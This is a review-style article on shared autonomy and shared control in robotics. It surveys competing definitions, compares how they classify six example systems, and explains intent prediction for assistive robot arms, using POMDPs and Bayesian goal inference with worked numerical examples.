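# Shared autonomy: machines that assist people and people who correct machines

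## What shared autonomy is and how its literature divides in two

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous system, usually a robot or a vehicle, share control of a task. For example, a powered wheelchair steers clear of a doorframe while its user holds the joystick, or a factory robot polishes a panel by itself while a technician adjusts how hard it presses. Engineers have built such systems since the early 1970s, when NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on them for operations in space. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues surveyed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024. Assistive robots were the most common application (49 papers), followed by general manipulation, such as picking up and placing objects (46), and medical robots (35).

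Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, divide the literature into work where an autonomous agent assists a human, as the wheelchair does, and work where a human assists an autonomous system, as the technician does. They also warn that definitions of shared autonomy and of the older, related term "shared control" vary. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) quotes a narrow definition that covers only tasks either party could do alone under ideal circumstances.

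### From teleoperation to full autonomy

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot directly through an interface such as a joystick, is at one end of the range. At the other end, the machine does the whole task without human control. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) divides the range into four levels: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy (the robot carries out surgical tasks while a surgeon watches) and full autonomy. Its example of shared control is the Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, which is used for manipulation at scales below a millimetre, such as surgery on the retina. The surgeon guides every movement of the tool, while the robot senses the force at the tool's tip and gradually pushes back in proportion to it. The resulting motion combines the surgeon's hand movement with a correction for tremor.

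Where to divide the range is partly a matter of convenience. For ground robots on rough terrain, *Tele-Traversability* (2026) also lists four modes, but they end at supervised autonomy and include a "safeguarded" mode between direct and shared control. Two other arrangements with established names are supervisory control, in which the person sets goals or instructions and the machine carries them out by itself, and traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns being in control.

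Stroppa, Selvaggio and colleagues (2021), in *Shared-Control Teleoperation Paradigms on a Soft Growing Robot Manipulator*, compared six control modes on one robot, a soft arm that lengthens by turning its tubular body inside out at the tip. Operators used it to pick up two foam cubes and place them in set positions. They controlled everything in the first mode and only the gripper in the last, with the robot taking a growing share of the movement in between. Performance improved as the robot took over more, especially where it could correct certain human errors, but operators were most engaged when they kept at least some of the control. Only two experts and two novices took part, and cameras had measured the cubes' positions before each trial, so the study is weak evidence of how well a robot would do in a cluttered room.

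The problem with teleoperation is mostly the interface. Input devices are noisy and may have fewer degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) than the robot they control. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that this makes operation tedious and many goals impossible to reach. The problem is bad with humanoid robots, because the operator has to manage the pose of both hands, the placing of the feet and the robot's balance all at once. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) lists clunky motions, failures and repeated attempts at the same task as the usual results.

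Full autonomy has a different problem. Many physical tasks vary a little from one instance to the next, and small errors ruin them. A sander that presses too hard can scorch the surface, and no two pieces of wood have quite the same properties. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* to explain that an autonomous robot would need sensors and models good enough to cover all the variation in advance. In their survey, Hagenow and colleagues judge that even more recent autonomy, based on generative models, "remains brittle" and has trouble generalising to open-world settings.

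Other reasons to keep a person involved have less to do with the robot's competence. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) gives three limitations of fully autonomous agents. The user's goal is internal and hard to deduce; taking users out of the control loop reduces their autonomy and can lower their engagement; and it matters whether technology assists people or replaces them. Better inference might make goals easier to deduce, but users would still lose control even if the robot were flawless.

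*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) uses a single scale for systems that average the human's and the robot's inputs. A weight of 0 means full human control, a weight of 1 means full robot control, and anything between is shared. This scale measures only how much each party contributes, so two systems can have the same weight even if the machine is helping the person in one and the person is helping the machine in the other.

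### One robot arm used in two ways

Suppose a person is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two cups on a table. The machine can't directly observe which cup the person wants, so it infers the likelier one from the joystick movements and guides the arm towards it.

The same arm could also hold a sander. It would follow a plan to sand a wooden board by itself, while a person nearby turned a knob to make it press harder on a tough patch or more lightly on a soft one. *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of sanding, in which the operator can adjust the force, the sanding speed and the tool's angle to the surface.

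Researchers describe both arrangements with the same few terms. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. With the cups, it is the arm's position and which cup the person wants. With the board, it includes the sander's position, the force on it and the hardness of the wood underneath. An *action* is what the agent does at one step, such as moving the hand slightly left or pressing slightly harder. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The plan for sanding the board is a simple policy.

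The *reward* is a numerical score for an action taken in a state. For the sander, it might be positive for a smooth surface and strongly negative for a scorched one. Javdani and colleagues instead use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Their costs can include a penalty for moving the arm differently from the joystick command, because earlier work suggested that users prefer to keep control authority.

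Part of the state is out of the machine's sight in both examples, and this is where *belief* comes in: the probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states. Suppose the machine begins with a probability of 0.5 on each cup. Suppose also that someone who wants the left cup pushes the joystick left eight times in ten, and someone who wants the right cup does so only twice in ten. After one push to the left, the probability of the left cup rises to 0.8, and after a second to about 0.94. (The figures are invented, but the rule, Bayes' rule, is the one that Javdani and colleagues apply.)

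A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, puts these pieces into one model of sequential choice. It has seven parts:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation once the agent has acted and arrived in a new state;
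- a reward function R;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The agent tries to maximize the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Since the agent cannot see the state, a common solution is a policy that maps each belief to an action. After every step, the agent updates its belief and uses the policy to choose its next action.

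In Javdani and colleagues' POMDP, the machine has exact information about the arm and is uncertain only about the user's goal. The observations are the user's inputs. The arm can sometimes help before it is clear which cup the user wants, depending on where the cups stand. If the hand is midway between two equally likely cups, no movement serves both goals, so the arm has to wait for more joystick input. If both cups are further ahead, the arm can help by moving forward even while they are equally likely. Computing the best action exactly is intractable, so they use an approximation.

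The sanding task can also be described as a POMDP. Here the machine has the goal from the start, a smooth board, but lacks information about the wood that the person may have. Hagenow and colleagues note that people often correct the sanding force by the sound of the tool or the look of the surface. A turn of the knob could therefore count as an observation about the hardness of the wood rather than about what the person wants. Their own controller, however, doesn't maintain a belief. It adds the person's adjustment to the planned value, so if the plan calls for 10 newtons and the person adds 3, the arm presses with 13. A designer can describe the task as a POMDP without building the machine around one.

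### The two categories

Asmar and Kochenderfer write that problems in shared autonomy often involve "assistance from an autonomous agent to a human" or "assistance from a human to the autonomous system". The arm with the cups is an example of the first, and the sander is an example of the second. In the surrounding text, they refer more generally to two agents and say that the party an autonomous agent assists is "often a human", so their description also allows for one machine assisting another.

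They take their description of assistance to the human from Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, which divides it into intent prediction and arbitration. Intent prediction estimates a person's goal or next action from what the person has done so far. Arbitration is the rule that combines the person's input and the machine's chosen action into the action carried out. With the cups, intent prediction estimates which cup the person wants, and arbitration determines how far the hand follows the joystick and how far it follows the machine. An earlier conference paper by Dragan and Srinivasa, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, named the same two components and argued for prediction on the grounds that a robot that only executes the user's input is limited by the inadequacies of the interface. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) still describes shared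 control in physical human-robot interaction in similar terms, as intent detection, arbitration and communication between the two parties.

Assistance to the machine is described more loosely, as something that "often involves forms of corrections". A correction is a human input that changes what an already acting machine does or will do. Asmar and Kochenderfer collect varied examples. In one, a robot learns from a person physically intervening in its movement. In another, a person gives a planner hints that modify its optimisation. In others, people reshape a robot's path in real time or, as with the sander, change variables such as force.

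The word "often" leaves room for their own work, which they place in this category. In their work, a person recommends an action and the machine treats the recommendation as evidence about the state of the world, much as a pilot weighs advice from air traffic control. The machine can decline the recommendation, and the person doesn't take over the controls.

The approaches, in their account, all aim to combine two agents' inputs to perform better than either agent would alone. This standard is demanding because a combination can outperform the weaker agent and still fall short of the stronger one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given system meets it.

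The 2022 paper uses the division to organise much of its section on previous work and to show where a new method belongs. It states the division in the section's opening paragraph, then discusses the two categories in turn. Asmar and Kochenderfer cite no earlier source for the division, offer no test for deciding hard cases and do not claim that every system falls on one side. Their later paper on action suggestions, *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), organises its related work differently and leaves out the two categories. This is little evidence against the division, since the later paper is about planning among several agents and draws on another literature.

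Stroppa and colleagues had expressed the underlying idea a year earlier, when they observed that one can interpret the sharing of control as assistance "not only from the human to the robot but also vice versa". They also distinguished techniques that replace some function of the operator's from techniques that begin with an autonomous robot and give the user control only in difficult situations. Neither group turned the direction of help into a classification with rules.

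This two-way division is not an agreed standard. Hagenow and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey by the main benefit to the person: improving the quality of human input (111 papers), minimising human input (43), minimising human time (31) and maximising human output (10). They chose this basis because shared control has long been meant to help people with work they would otherwise do manually. On that view, even the person correcting a sanding robot benefits, because the robot does most of the sanding. The survey therefore puts interfaces for correcting an autonomous robot under minimising human input, along with methods that let a person steer a many-jointed arm with a simple joystick.

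## Where definitions of shared control and shared autonomy disagree

Researchers have never agreed on what "shared control" and "shared autonomy" mean. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed work on cars, surgery, brain-machine interfaces and learning, and found that studies often use "shared control" without defining it. Existing definitions differ on whether the person and the machine must act at the same time, which part of the task they must share, whether either could do the task alone, and who sets the machine's level of autonomy. Whether a driver who takes the wheel back from an autopilot is sharing control with it depends on the definition.

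### From supervisory control to shared autonomy

Supervisory control is the oldest of the terms. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed it in "Supervisory control of remote manipulation" (*IEEE Spectrum*, October 1967). In *Telerobotics* (2016), Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues link the idea to research on time delay, which began in the early 1960s. An operator who steers a distant robot by joystick sees the result of each movement late, so small errors grow before the operator can correct them. If the operator sends a goal instead, the robot can correct its own errors immediately. NASA's operators command the Mars rovers this way because the delay is several minutes.

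The term "supervisory control" soon took on a looser meaning. In their history of the terms, which Sheridan reviewed, Hagenow and colleagues write that it became an umbrella term for many teleoperation systems, including some with a degree of autonomy. An evaluation with the same main title as the 1967 article, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, describes it as control "traded between man and computer", which other researchers treat as separate from supervisory control.

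The name "shared control" distinguished the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's work of the early 1970s from supervisory control, because the person and the computer cooperated at a lower level, closer to the robot's movements. The first systems observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and took suitable action, much as the arm does with the two cups. Researchers at first classed shared control and traded control as kinds of supervisory control. Niemeyer and colleagues instead place shared control on a spectrum between direct control and supervisory control, but note that real systems often include parts of all three.

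The term "shared autonomy" came nearly twenty years after "shared control". One of its earliest uses was for ROTEX, a robot that the German Aerospace Center flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Signals took six to seven seconds to travel to the robot and back, which was too long for the operator on the ground to feel the forces on the gripper, so the robot used its own sensors to control tasks such as turning a shaft. Supervisory systems of the 1960s had dealt with much the same problem in a similar way, but under a different name.

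The new name also lacked a clear boundary. According to Hagenow and colleagues, early papers used "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably. In 1994 the roboticist Hajime Asama defined shared autonomy as a cooperative system between machines and humans, which would cover almost any robot with an operator. Meanwhile, the older term spread. Abbink and colleagues searched the database of the IEEE, an engineering society, for "shared control" and found 348 publications from 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 from 2000 to 2016.

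### Acting together or taking turns

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gives the simplest definition, which is also one of the earliest. It defines sharing control as when "both human and computer are active at the same time", and trading control as when "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is".

Suppose an undersea robot arm has to take a nut off a bolt. If the operator moves the gripper towards the nut while the computer keeps it in line with the bolt, they share control. If the operator positions the gripper, presses a button and leaves the computer to unscrew the nut, they trade control.

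Many researchers still make this distinction. Hofland, Wildenbeest and colleagues, in *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks*, sort concepts for the remote control of household robots into the same two groups. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built both kinds into one driving simulator. In the shared mode, the driver and the automation could turn the steering wheel at the same time, so a firm turn by the driver changed the car's path without shutting off the automation. In the traded mode, a driver torque above 0.2 newton metres also cut the automation's authority to zero, and the automation began to regain it only after the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

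Some definitions make the condition stricter. Abbink and colleagues quote one from a 2006 paper on brain-machine interfaces by Kim and colleagues, who called their method "continuous shared control". It was continuous because the interaction was immediate, without waiting for a planner or switching between operators, and shared because the command always reflected input from both the brain and the robot's sensors. Under this definition, a robot that ignores the person's signal for part of a movement isn't sharing control during that part.

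Even specialists can confuse shared control with traded control. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) attributes the definitions of both to Sheridan and Verplank but swaps them, so that both parties are active at once in traded control and take turns in shared control. This is probably a slip, because elsewhere the review describes shared control as continuous cooperation between driver and automation.

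Sheridan and Verplank's definition also depends on what counts as being "active". A computer that monitors the road and beeps when another car gets too close is doing something, but it isn't steering or braking. Similarly, a person who watches a robot work and is ready to stop it is doing something, but isn't directing its movements. If watching counts as activity, much of supervisory control becomes shared control. If only movement commands count, a person who gives a robot useful information may not be sharing control.

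### Which part of the task

In 1989, Sheridan defined shared control differently, as control in which the human supervises some variables and directly controls others. This definition emphasizes how the person and the machine divide the task, and Abbink and colleagues object that it doesn't make clear which variables count. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, seems to qualify because the driver supervises the speed and does the steering.

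Reviewers classify adaptive cruise control differently. Wang and colleagues use it as their example of "task-level" shared control, in which the driver hands some subtasks to the automation and keeps the rest. They contrast this with "servo-level" shared control, in which the driver's and the automation's outputs combine into one command to the vehicle. Abbink and colleagues say that adaptive cruise control trades control, since the automation takes over the whole task of following the car in front until the driver takes it back. Both descriptions are accurate, because the driver and the automation share the work of driving as a whole but take turns controlling the speed.

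Other definitions divide the task into higher and lower levels but disagree about which level goes to the human. Abbink and colleagues quote a 2005 paper by Griffin and colleagues in which the human keeps access to the low-level forces and motions while the remote system controls some aspects of the task. They also quote a 2006 paper by O'Malley and colleagues in which the robot can take the low-level functions while the human keeps high-level control. A robot that maintained its grip while a person decided where to move the object would fit the second definition more naturally than the first.

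In human-factors research, Endsley and Kaber (1999) used "shared control" for one level on a scale of automation, between manual and supervisory control. At this level, the human and the computer both generate options, the human alone chooses among them, and the two carry out the choice together. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank, Endsley and Kaber specify who makes the decision. A system in which the machine made the final choice would not be shared control by their definition, however closely it worked with the human.

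Niemeyer and colleagues give the widest of these definitions. They count a robot as under shared control if the user's direct commands and the robot's own sensing or autonomy together control its motion, or if virtual reality or another automatic aid adds to the feedback the user gets. The second condition includes systems where the machine has no part in controlling the motion. For example, an operator who steers a robot entirely by hand while a computer highlights obstacles on the screen would be sharing control.

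Researchers who agree that the person and the controller should both contribute to the same movement also disagree about how to combine their contributions. In *input-mixing* shared control, the system combines the person's command with the controller's after the person has given it. In *haptic* shared control, the person and the controller both push on the same device, such as a steering wheel, and its position becomes the command.

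Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees, the controller would choose 4, and the system gives them equal weight. With input mixing, the car steers as if the wheel were at 7 degrees, but the wheel in the driver's hands stays at 10. With haptic sharing, a motor pushes the wheel back towards 4. The driver can feel this and either give way or push harder, and the car follows the wheel wherever it ends up. (The numbers are invented.)

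Wang and colleagues call the haptic kind "direct" and input mixing "indirect", and count both as shared control. Abbink and colleagues also count both, but they think input mixing in cars has two drawbacks: the automation has final control over the steering, and the driver can't tell what it is doing unless the designer adds other feedback. They accept input mixing more readily for brain-controlled wheelchairs, since many users have little or no voluntary muscle activity and couldn't use a haptic device.

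### Abbink and colleagues' definition

After reviewing earlier definitions, Abbink and colleagues proposed a new one with four conditions. The human and the robot must be "interacting congruently", and they must do so in a "perception-action cycle". The task must be "dynamic", and it must be one "that either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances". By "robot" they mean any designed system with some intelligence and autonomy that interacts physically with its environment, including cars and wheelchairs.

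"Congruently" here means at the same time. This condition excludes traded control, in which the human leaves the control loop and later rejoins it. It also excludes purely manual control and full automation, because each lacks one of the two parties.

Abbink and colleagues exclude collision warnings from shared control, along with systems that support decisions or plan missions, because these systems don't complete a perception-action cycle by themselves. The cycle consists of observing the situation, acting on it, observing the result and acting again. A collision warning helps the driver observe but not act. Abbink and colleagues accept that the excluded systems may provide inputs to a shared controller.

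They say little about "dynamic", which presumably means that the situation keeps changing while the human and the robot work. Steering a car is dynamic in this sense.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. It excludes stability control in high-performance cars and aircraft when the computer corrects faster than any human could, because the human couldn't do that task if the computer failed. Yet Abbink and colleagues include exoskeletons, robotic prostheses and intelligent wheelchairs, which they describe as supporting the human "beyond physical limitations". Many people use these devices because they can't make the movement alone. Abbink and colleagues may have meant the phrase "under ideal circumstances" to cover such cases. A person with weak legs could walk if the legs were stronger, whereas no change of circumstances would give a pilot a computer's reaction time. But they don't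 explain this, and a reader could reasonably interpret the condition differently.

The word "either" is also ambiguous. It could mean that at least one party must be able to do the task alone, or that both must. The exclusion of stability control suggests that both must, because the computer can do that task alone but the human can't.

This definition applies to more levels of a task than many earlier ones. Abbink and colleagues hold that the two parties can share a plan or a decision as well as a movement, provided they arrive at it jointly and the result can differ from what either would have produced alone. In one of their examples, a wheelchair's user and its controller both influence the decision to turn at the next suitable place. The system has to announce its choice early enough for the user to overrule it.

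Abbink and colleagues add three axioms for designing and evaluating shared control. The first requires the system to combine the parties' efforts so that each directly perceives how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see what the vehicle or robot does. It is unclear whether this axiom is part of the definition or only design advice. They exclude "gating", in which a signal from one party lets the other take control, from their definition because it violates the axiom. But they also discuss robots for heart surgery that move with the heartbeat so that the surgeon can work on a still image. These robots don't continuously communicate the automatic controller's activity to the surgeon, which seems to violate the same axiom, yet Abbink and colleagues still call this a form of shared control. They may be judging by whether both parties act at the same time, as the surgeon and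 controller do but the parties in gating don't.

### Who sets the level of autonomy

None of these definitions separates shared control from shared autonomy. In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues distinguish them by who adjusts the machine's level of autonomy. In shared control, a human sets the level, usually before the task starts, and may change it by hand. In shared autonomy, the system changes it automatically, based on what it has inferred about the person or the surroundings. Selvaggio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had used the terms interchangeably until then.

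Their formula for the general case is

u = h(u_h, u_a; θ),

where u is the command that the robot carries out, u_h is the human's input, u_a is the autonomous controller's input and h is the arbitration function. The last term, θ, stands for the robot's understanding of the human, the task or the environment, such as an estimate of what the person intends. In shared control θ drops out, and the command depends only on the two inputs. A common choice for a single variable is

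u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_a,

with α between 0 and 1. Here 1 means full human control, the reverse of Farhadi and colleagues' scale.

In the two-cup example, a designer might fix α at 0.5, so that the arm moves halfway between the joystick's command and the controller's command throughout the task. Selvaggio and colleagues would call this shared control. If α instead fell as the arm's estimate of which cup the person wanted became more certain, the same equation would describe shared autonomy. Selvaggio and colleagues say that the same arbitration function can serve both.

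The distinction reflects a real difference in how systems behave. A fixed weight is easier for a user to get used to, while an adaptive one can reduce the machine's influence when its confidence is low. But using the distinction to define the two terms conflicts with much of the literature. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's first "shared control" systems inferred the operator's task, which makes them look more like shared autonomy. Selvaggio and colleagues classify policy blending based on predicted intent as shared autonomy, while Dragan and Srinivasa's paper on policy blending has "shared control" in its title. Wang and colleagues use the same weighted average for cars, allow the weight to be fixed or continuously adaptive, and call both versions shared control.

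Some systems are hard to place even if one accepts the rule. Selvaggio and colleagues classify robots that override the operator to avoid obstacles as shared control. These robots take authority from the operator when they sense an obstacle nearby and return it further away, so their level of autonomy seems to change. But one could also say that only the autonomous input u_a changes, while the rule for combining the inputs stays fixed. Whether the level of autonomy changes therefore depends on how the engineer writes the equation.

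In a 2023 survey, Li and colleagues tried new terms, sorting methods for remotely operated robots into semi-autonomous control, state-guidance shared control and state-fusion shared control. They kept "shared control" in two of the three names and dropped "shared autonomy".

Hagenow and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. They observe that "shared control" is more common for systems in which the human intervenes at a low level, probably because it is the older term, and that "shared autonomy" is becoming more popular. But they argue that the two have similar conceptual foundations and overlap in practice, and that both are likely to stay popular. Their survey also includes systems in which the human and the machine don't share control simultaneously. Of its 195 papers, 12 use traded control and 14 use supervisory control, though some papers may be counted in both groups. A survey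 that used Abbink and colleagues' definition would have excluded many of these papers.

### Six cases

The table below applies six of the definitions to six systems. In steering-wheel guidance, a motor pushes on the wheel while the driver holds it. In the handover, an autopilot gives all control back to the driver. The sanding robot is the one from the earlier example, and the last machine receives suggestions that it can decline.

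| Case | Sheridan and Verplank | Sheridan (1989) | Endsley and Kaber | Niemeyer and colleagues | Abbink and colleagues | Selvaggio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel guidance | shared | not shared | unclear | shared | shared | either term |
| Autopilot handover | traded | not shared | not shared | not shared | traded | either term |
| Collision warning | unclear | not shared | not shared | shared | not shared | neither term |
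| Exoskeleton | shared | unclear | unclear | shared | shared | either term |
| Sanding robot with live corrections | shared | shared | unclear | shared | probably shared | shared control |
| Machine that receives advice | unclear | not shared | not shared | unclear | doubtful | unclear |

Abbink and colleagues discuss the first four cases. Most of the other entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions. Niemeyer and colleagues wrote their definitions for robots at a distance and set exoskeletons apart because the user touches the robot directly. Their column shows how the wording would apply without the restriction to distant robots.

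No case has the same answer in every column. Steering-wheel guidance comes closest to a standard example, but it fits Sheridan's 1989 definition badly because the driver and the motor both act on one variable instead of controlling different ones. The sanding robot fits that definition better because the person supervises the path and directly adjusts the force.

Whether a handover between driver and car counts as sharing depends on whether sharing has to be simultaneous. For Sheridan and Verplank, a handover is the opposite of sharing because the driver and the car are in control at different times. Selvaggio and colleagues don't discuss handovers in these terms, but their formula allows α to jump from 0 to 1, so a handover would be only an extreme change of weight. It would count as shared control if the driver makes the switch, and as shared autonomy if the car decides to make it because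 of something it has inferred about the driver or the road.

The definitions divide differently over the collision warning. Niemeyer and colleagues count it as shared control because it adds to the driver's feedback. Selvaggio and colleagues' formula does not cover it, because the arbitration function combines the driver's control input with the machine's, and here the machine contributes none.

### Takeovers and advice under the narrow definition

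Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control would exclude part of what Asmar and Kochenderfer call assistance from a human to an autonomous system. This is an inference, since the definition is four years older than that classification and neither paper discusses the other's categories. When a person corrects the machine by taking over for a time, even to fix a single mistake, the person's control replaces the machine's. That makes the correction traded control, which the definition excludes.

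Corrections that a person makes while the machine keeps working can still count as shared control. George and colleagues, who include Abbink, describe haptic shared control as a mode where the driver "continuously corrects the automation". The sanding robot probably qualifies for a similar reason while the person is adjusting it. If the person turns the knob once and then only watches for ten minutes, the robot's status is less clear, because it is acting alone for most of that time.

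Advice is a less clear case. Abbink and colleagues exclude decision support because it doesn't complete the perception-action cycle. They mean machines that support people, but the same reasoning seems to apply when a person advises a machine, because the machine observes, decides and acts while the person only contributes information. The adviser may also be unable to do the task alone, as when an air traffic controller who can't fly the aircraft helps a pilot to land.

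However, Abbink and colleagues allow people and robots to share decisions. A suggestion can change what a machine chooses, and a person who watches the result and makes another suggestion is taking part in a kind of cycle. Their first axiom would then require the person to perceive directly how the machine used the suggestion. A machine that reported whether it had accepted the suggestion would come closer to meeting this requirement than one that ignored it without reporting that it had.

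The same definition also excludes some systems that help the human. Hagenow and colleagues describe "autocomplete" systems, in which a robot observes the operator's first movements and takes over once it is confident that it can finish the task. The definition excludes these systems because the robot and the operator take turns. It also excludes collision warnings.

Abbink and colleagues had practical reasons for excluding handovers from their definition of shared control. Experience with traded control, especially in aviation, had shown that operators who act as a backup for automation can lose skills, lose track of the situation and rely too much on the machine. Handing control back is hardest when conditions change quickly and the robot reaches its limits with little warning. The researchers expected a person who stays physically involved to notice such changes sooner and respond better.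 Using one name for continuous cooperation and handovers would also make the two harder to compare.

They don't claim that sharing is always better. Traded control may be preferable when the system can reliably recognise that it needs help and give the person enough time to respond, since the person can then safely attend to something else. They also admit that solid evidence for the advantages of sharing over trading was lacking, because researchers, themselves included, had mostly tested shared systems in the conditions they had designed them for. One exception they cite is a study in heavy traffic on expressways around Minneapolis-Saint Paul. Drivers there preferred an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot to adaptive cruise control, mainly because they kept having to switch the cruise control off and on again in the traffic. The study shows what annoyed drivers in one kind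 of traffic, but it provides little evidence about safety when automation fails.

The conflict with Asmar and Kochenderfer is partly about terminology. Abbink and colleagues place gating under a broader term, "co-operative control", and cite a proposal to treat shared control as a subset of "cooperative guidance and control", which would also include traded control. Takeovers and continuous corrections would then belong to the same field under different headings. If "shared autonomy" is the broad term, as it is for Asmar and Kochenderfer, it can include takeovers and advice without contradicting the narrower definition of shared control. The definitions contradict each other only when someone treats the two terms as synonyms, as Hagenow and colleagues do, and then applies Abbink and colleagues' conditions to both.

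## Assistance to the human: predicting what the person wants

The simplest way for a robot to find out what a person wants is to ask. For example, *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026) describes robots that take the operator's intent from a prompt in ordinary language. Dragan and Srinivasa prefer to predict intent from the person's movement. They argue that this is often faster and more natural than choosing an object on a screen, and that a person can switch to another object just by moving towards it.

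### From a movement to a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa base prediction on inverse reinforcement learning, which means working backwards from someone's behaviour to the costs or rewards that would explain it. The robot starts with a set of candidate goals, such as the cups on the table, and a prior probability P(G) for each goal G. Every path to a goal has a cost, which could simply be its length. The robot assumes that the person prefers cheap paths but doesn't follow them perfectly, so the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises:

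P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C_G(ξ)).

Here ξ is a path and C_G(ξ) is its cost for someone heading to G. Adding 1 to the cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

The robot has to decide before the person finishes, when it has seen only the part of the path from the start S to the current input U. An exact calculation would add up every way of completing the movement, which takes too long for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use only the cheapest completion, and Bayes' rule gives

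P(G | ξ_S→U) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C_G(ξ_S→U) − C_G(ξ\*_U→G)) / exp(−C_G(ξ\*_S→G)),

where ξ\* is the cheapest path between two points. The first cost is what the person has already spent, the second is the least that remains, and the third is what the best path from the start would have cost. Together they measure the detour: how much longer the path is, at best, than it needed to be for that goal. Dividing by the cost of the best path stops the formula from penalising a goal just because it is far away. Strictly, this short version holds for quadratic costs, but Dragan and Srinivasa also illustrate it with path length, as in the following example.

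Two cups each stand 6 units from the robot's hand, and the robot gives each a prior probability of 0.5 of being the one the person wants. The person moves the hand 3 units in a straight line, which leaves 3.2 units to cup A and 5.2 to cup B. The total path is then 6.2 units to cup A, a detour of 0.2, or 8.2 units to cup B, a detour of 2.2. The movement is exp(−0.2)/exp(−2.2) = e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the person wants cup A than if they want cup B. The probability of cup A rises from 0.5 to 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88.

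This result depends on how closely the robot expects people to keep to low-cost paths, which many versions of the formula represent by multiplying the cost by a number β. Cup A's probability would be 0.73 with β at 0.5 and 0.98 with β at 2. Asmar and Kochenderfer call this kind of model "noisy rational" and trace it to work in psychology.

The formula uses the person's starting point as well as the hand's present position. To test whether the starting point helps, Dragan and Srinivasa compared the formula with "amnesic" prediction, which picks the goal nearest the current input. Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their own bodies and used it to grasp one of two objects on a table. The researchers later ran both methods on the recorded movements and measured the fraction of each movement during which the prediction was right. The formula was right for significantly longer.

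The comparison put the amnesic method at a disadvantage because the target was always the farther object. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that correcting for this would raise its average success rate by almost 0.5, but that it would still perform worse. However, the comparison used only two objects, and Dragan and Srinivasa expect prediction to get harder as the number of goals increases.

### Other ways to infer a goal

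A goal can be something other than an object to grasp. *CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer-controlled dog that helps a human player hunt three ghosts in a maze. The ghosts run away from both, and only the player can shoot them, so the dog helps corner them. Planning for the whole game at once would mean covering every combination of positions, which grow exponentially in number with each added ghost. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divided the game into subtasks of one ghost each.

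They solved each subtask in advance as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the full state. The solution gives each pair of moves by the player and the dog a value, Q, which is the total reward they can expect if they make those moves and play well afterwards. In the dog's model, the player is more likely to make moves with a high Q for the ghost the player is after. The dog then uses Bayes' rule to work out from the player's moves how likely each ghost is to be the target. This calculation is much like the one for the cups, with high values in place of low costs.

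Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with the program controlling the dog and once with an expert from the research team, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated the program at least as useful as the expert more than half the time. The fourth level included a route that could have led to any of the three ghosts, and the program took several turns to identify the right one, longer than the expert took. On the fifth level, which was larger but less ambiguous, players took only 4.3% longer with the program than with the expert. These results measure how well the dog helped, so they are only indirect evidence of how often it had the right ghost.

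Javdani and colleagues also assume that people tend to choose efficient movements, but their POMDP tracks the probability of every possible goal instead of picking the most likely one.

Other methods rely on the direction of movement. *A Semi-Autonomous Telemanipulation Order-Picking Control Based on Estimating Operator Intent* (2025) describes a robot that picks boxes from a stack. The method extends a line from the gripper along its direction of movement and records where the line meets the front of the stack. It repeats this throughout the movement, on the assumption that the points will cluster around the box the operator wants.

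Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, compare the joystick input with the movement the robot would make for each goal. They make the likelihood of the input proportional to exp[β(cos φ + 1)], where φ is the angle between the two movements. In the cup example, the hand sets off about 15 degrees from the line to cup A and 60 degrees from the line to cup B. The cosines are 0.97 and 0.50, so with β = 1 the first update raises the probability of cup A from 0.5 to about 0.61, and further updates raise it more. This method can also handle tasks such as opening an oven, where the right movement isn't a straight line to an object.

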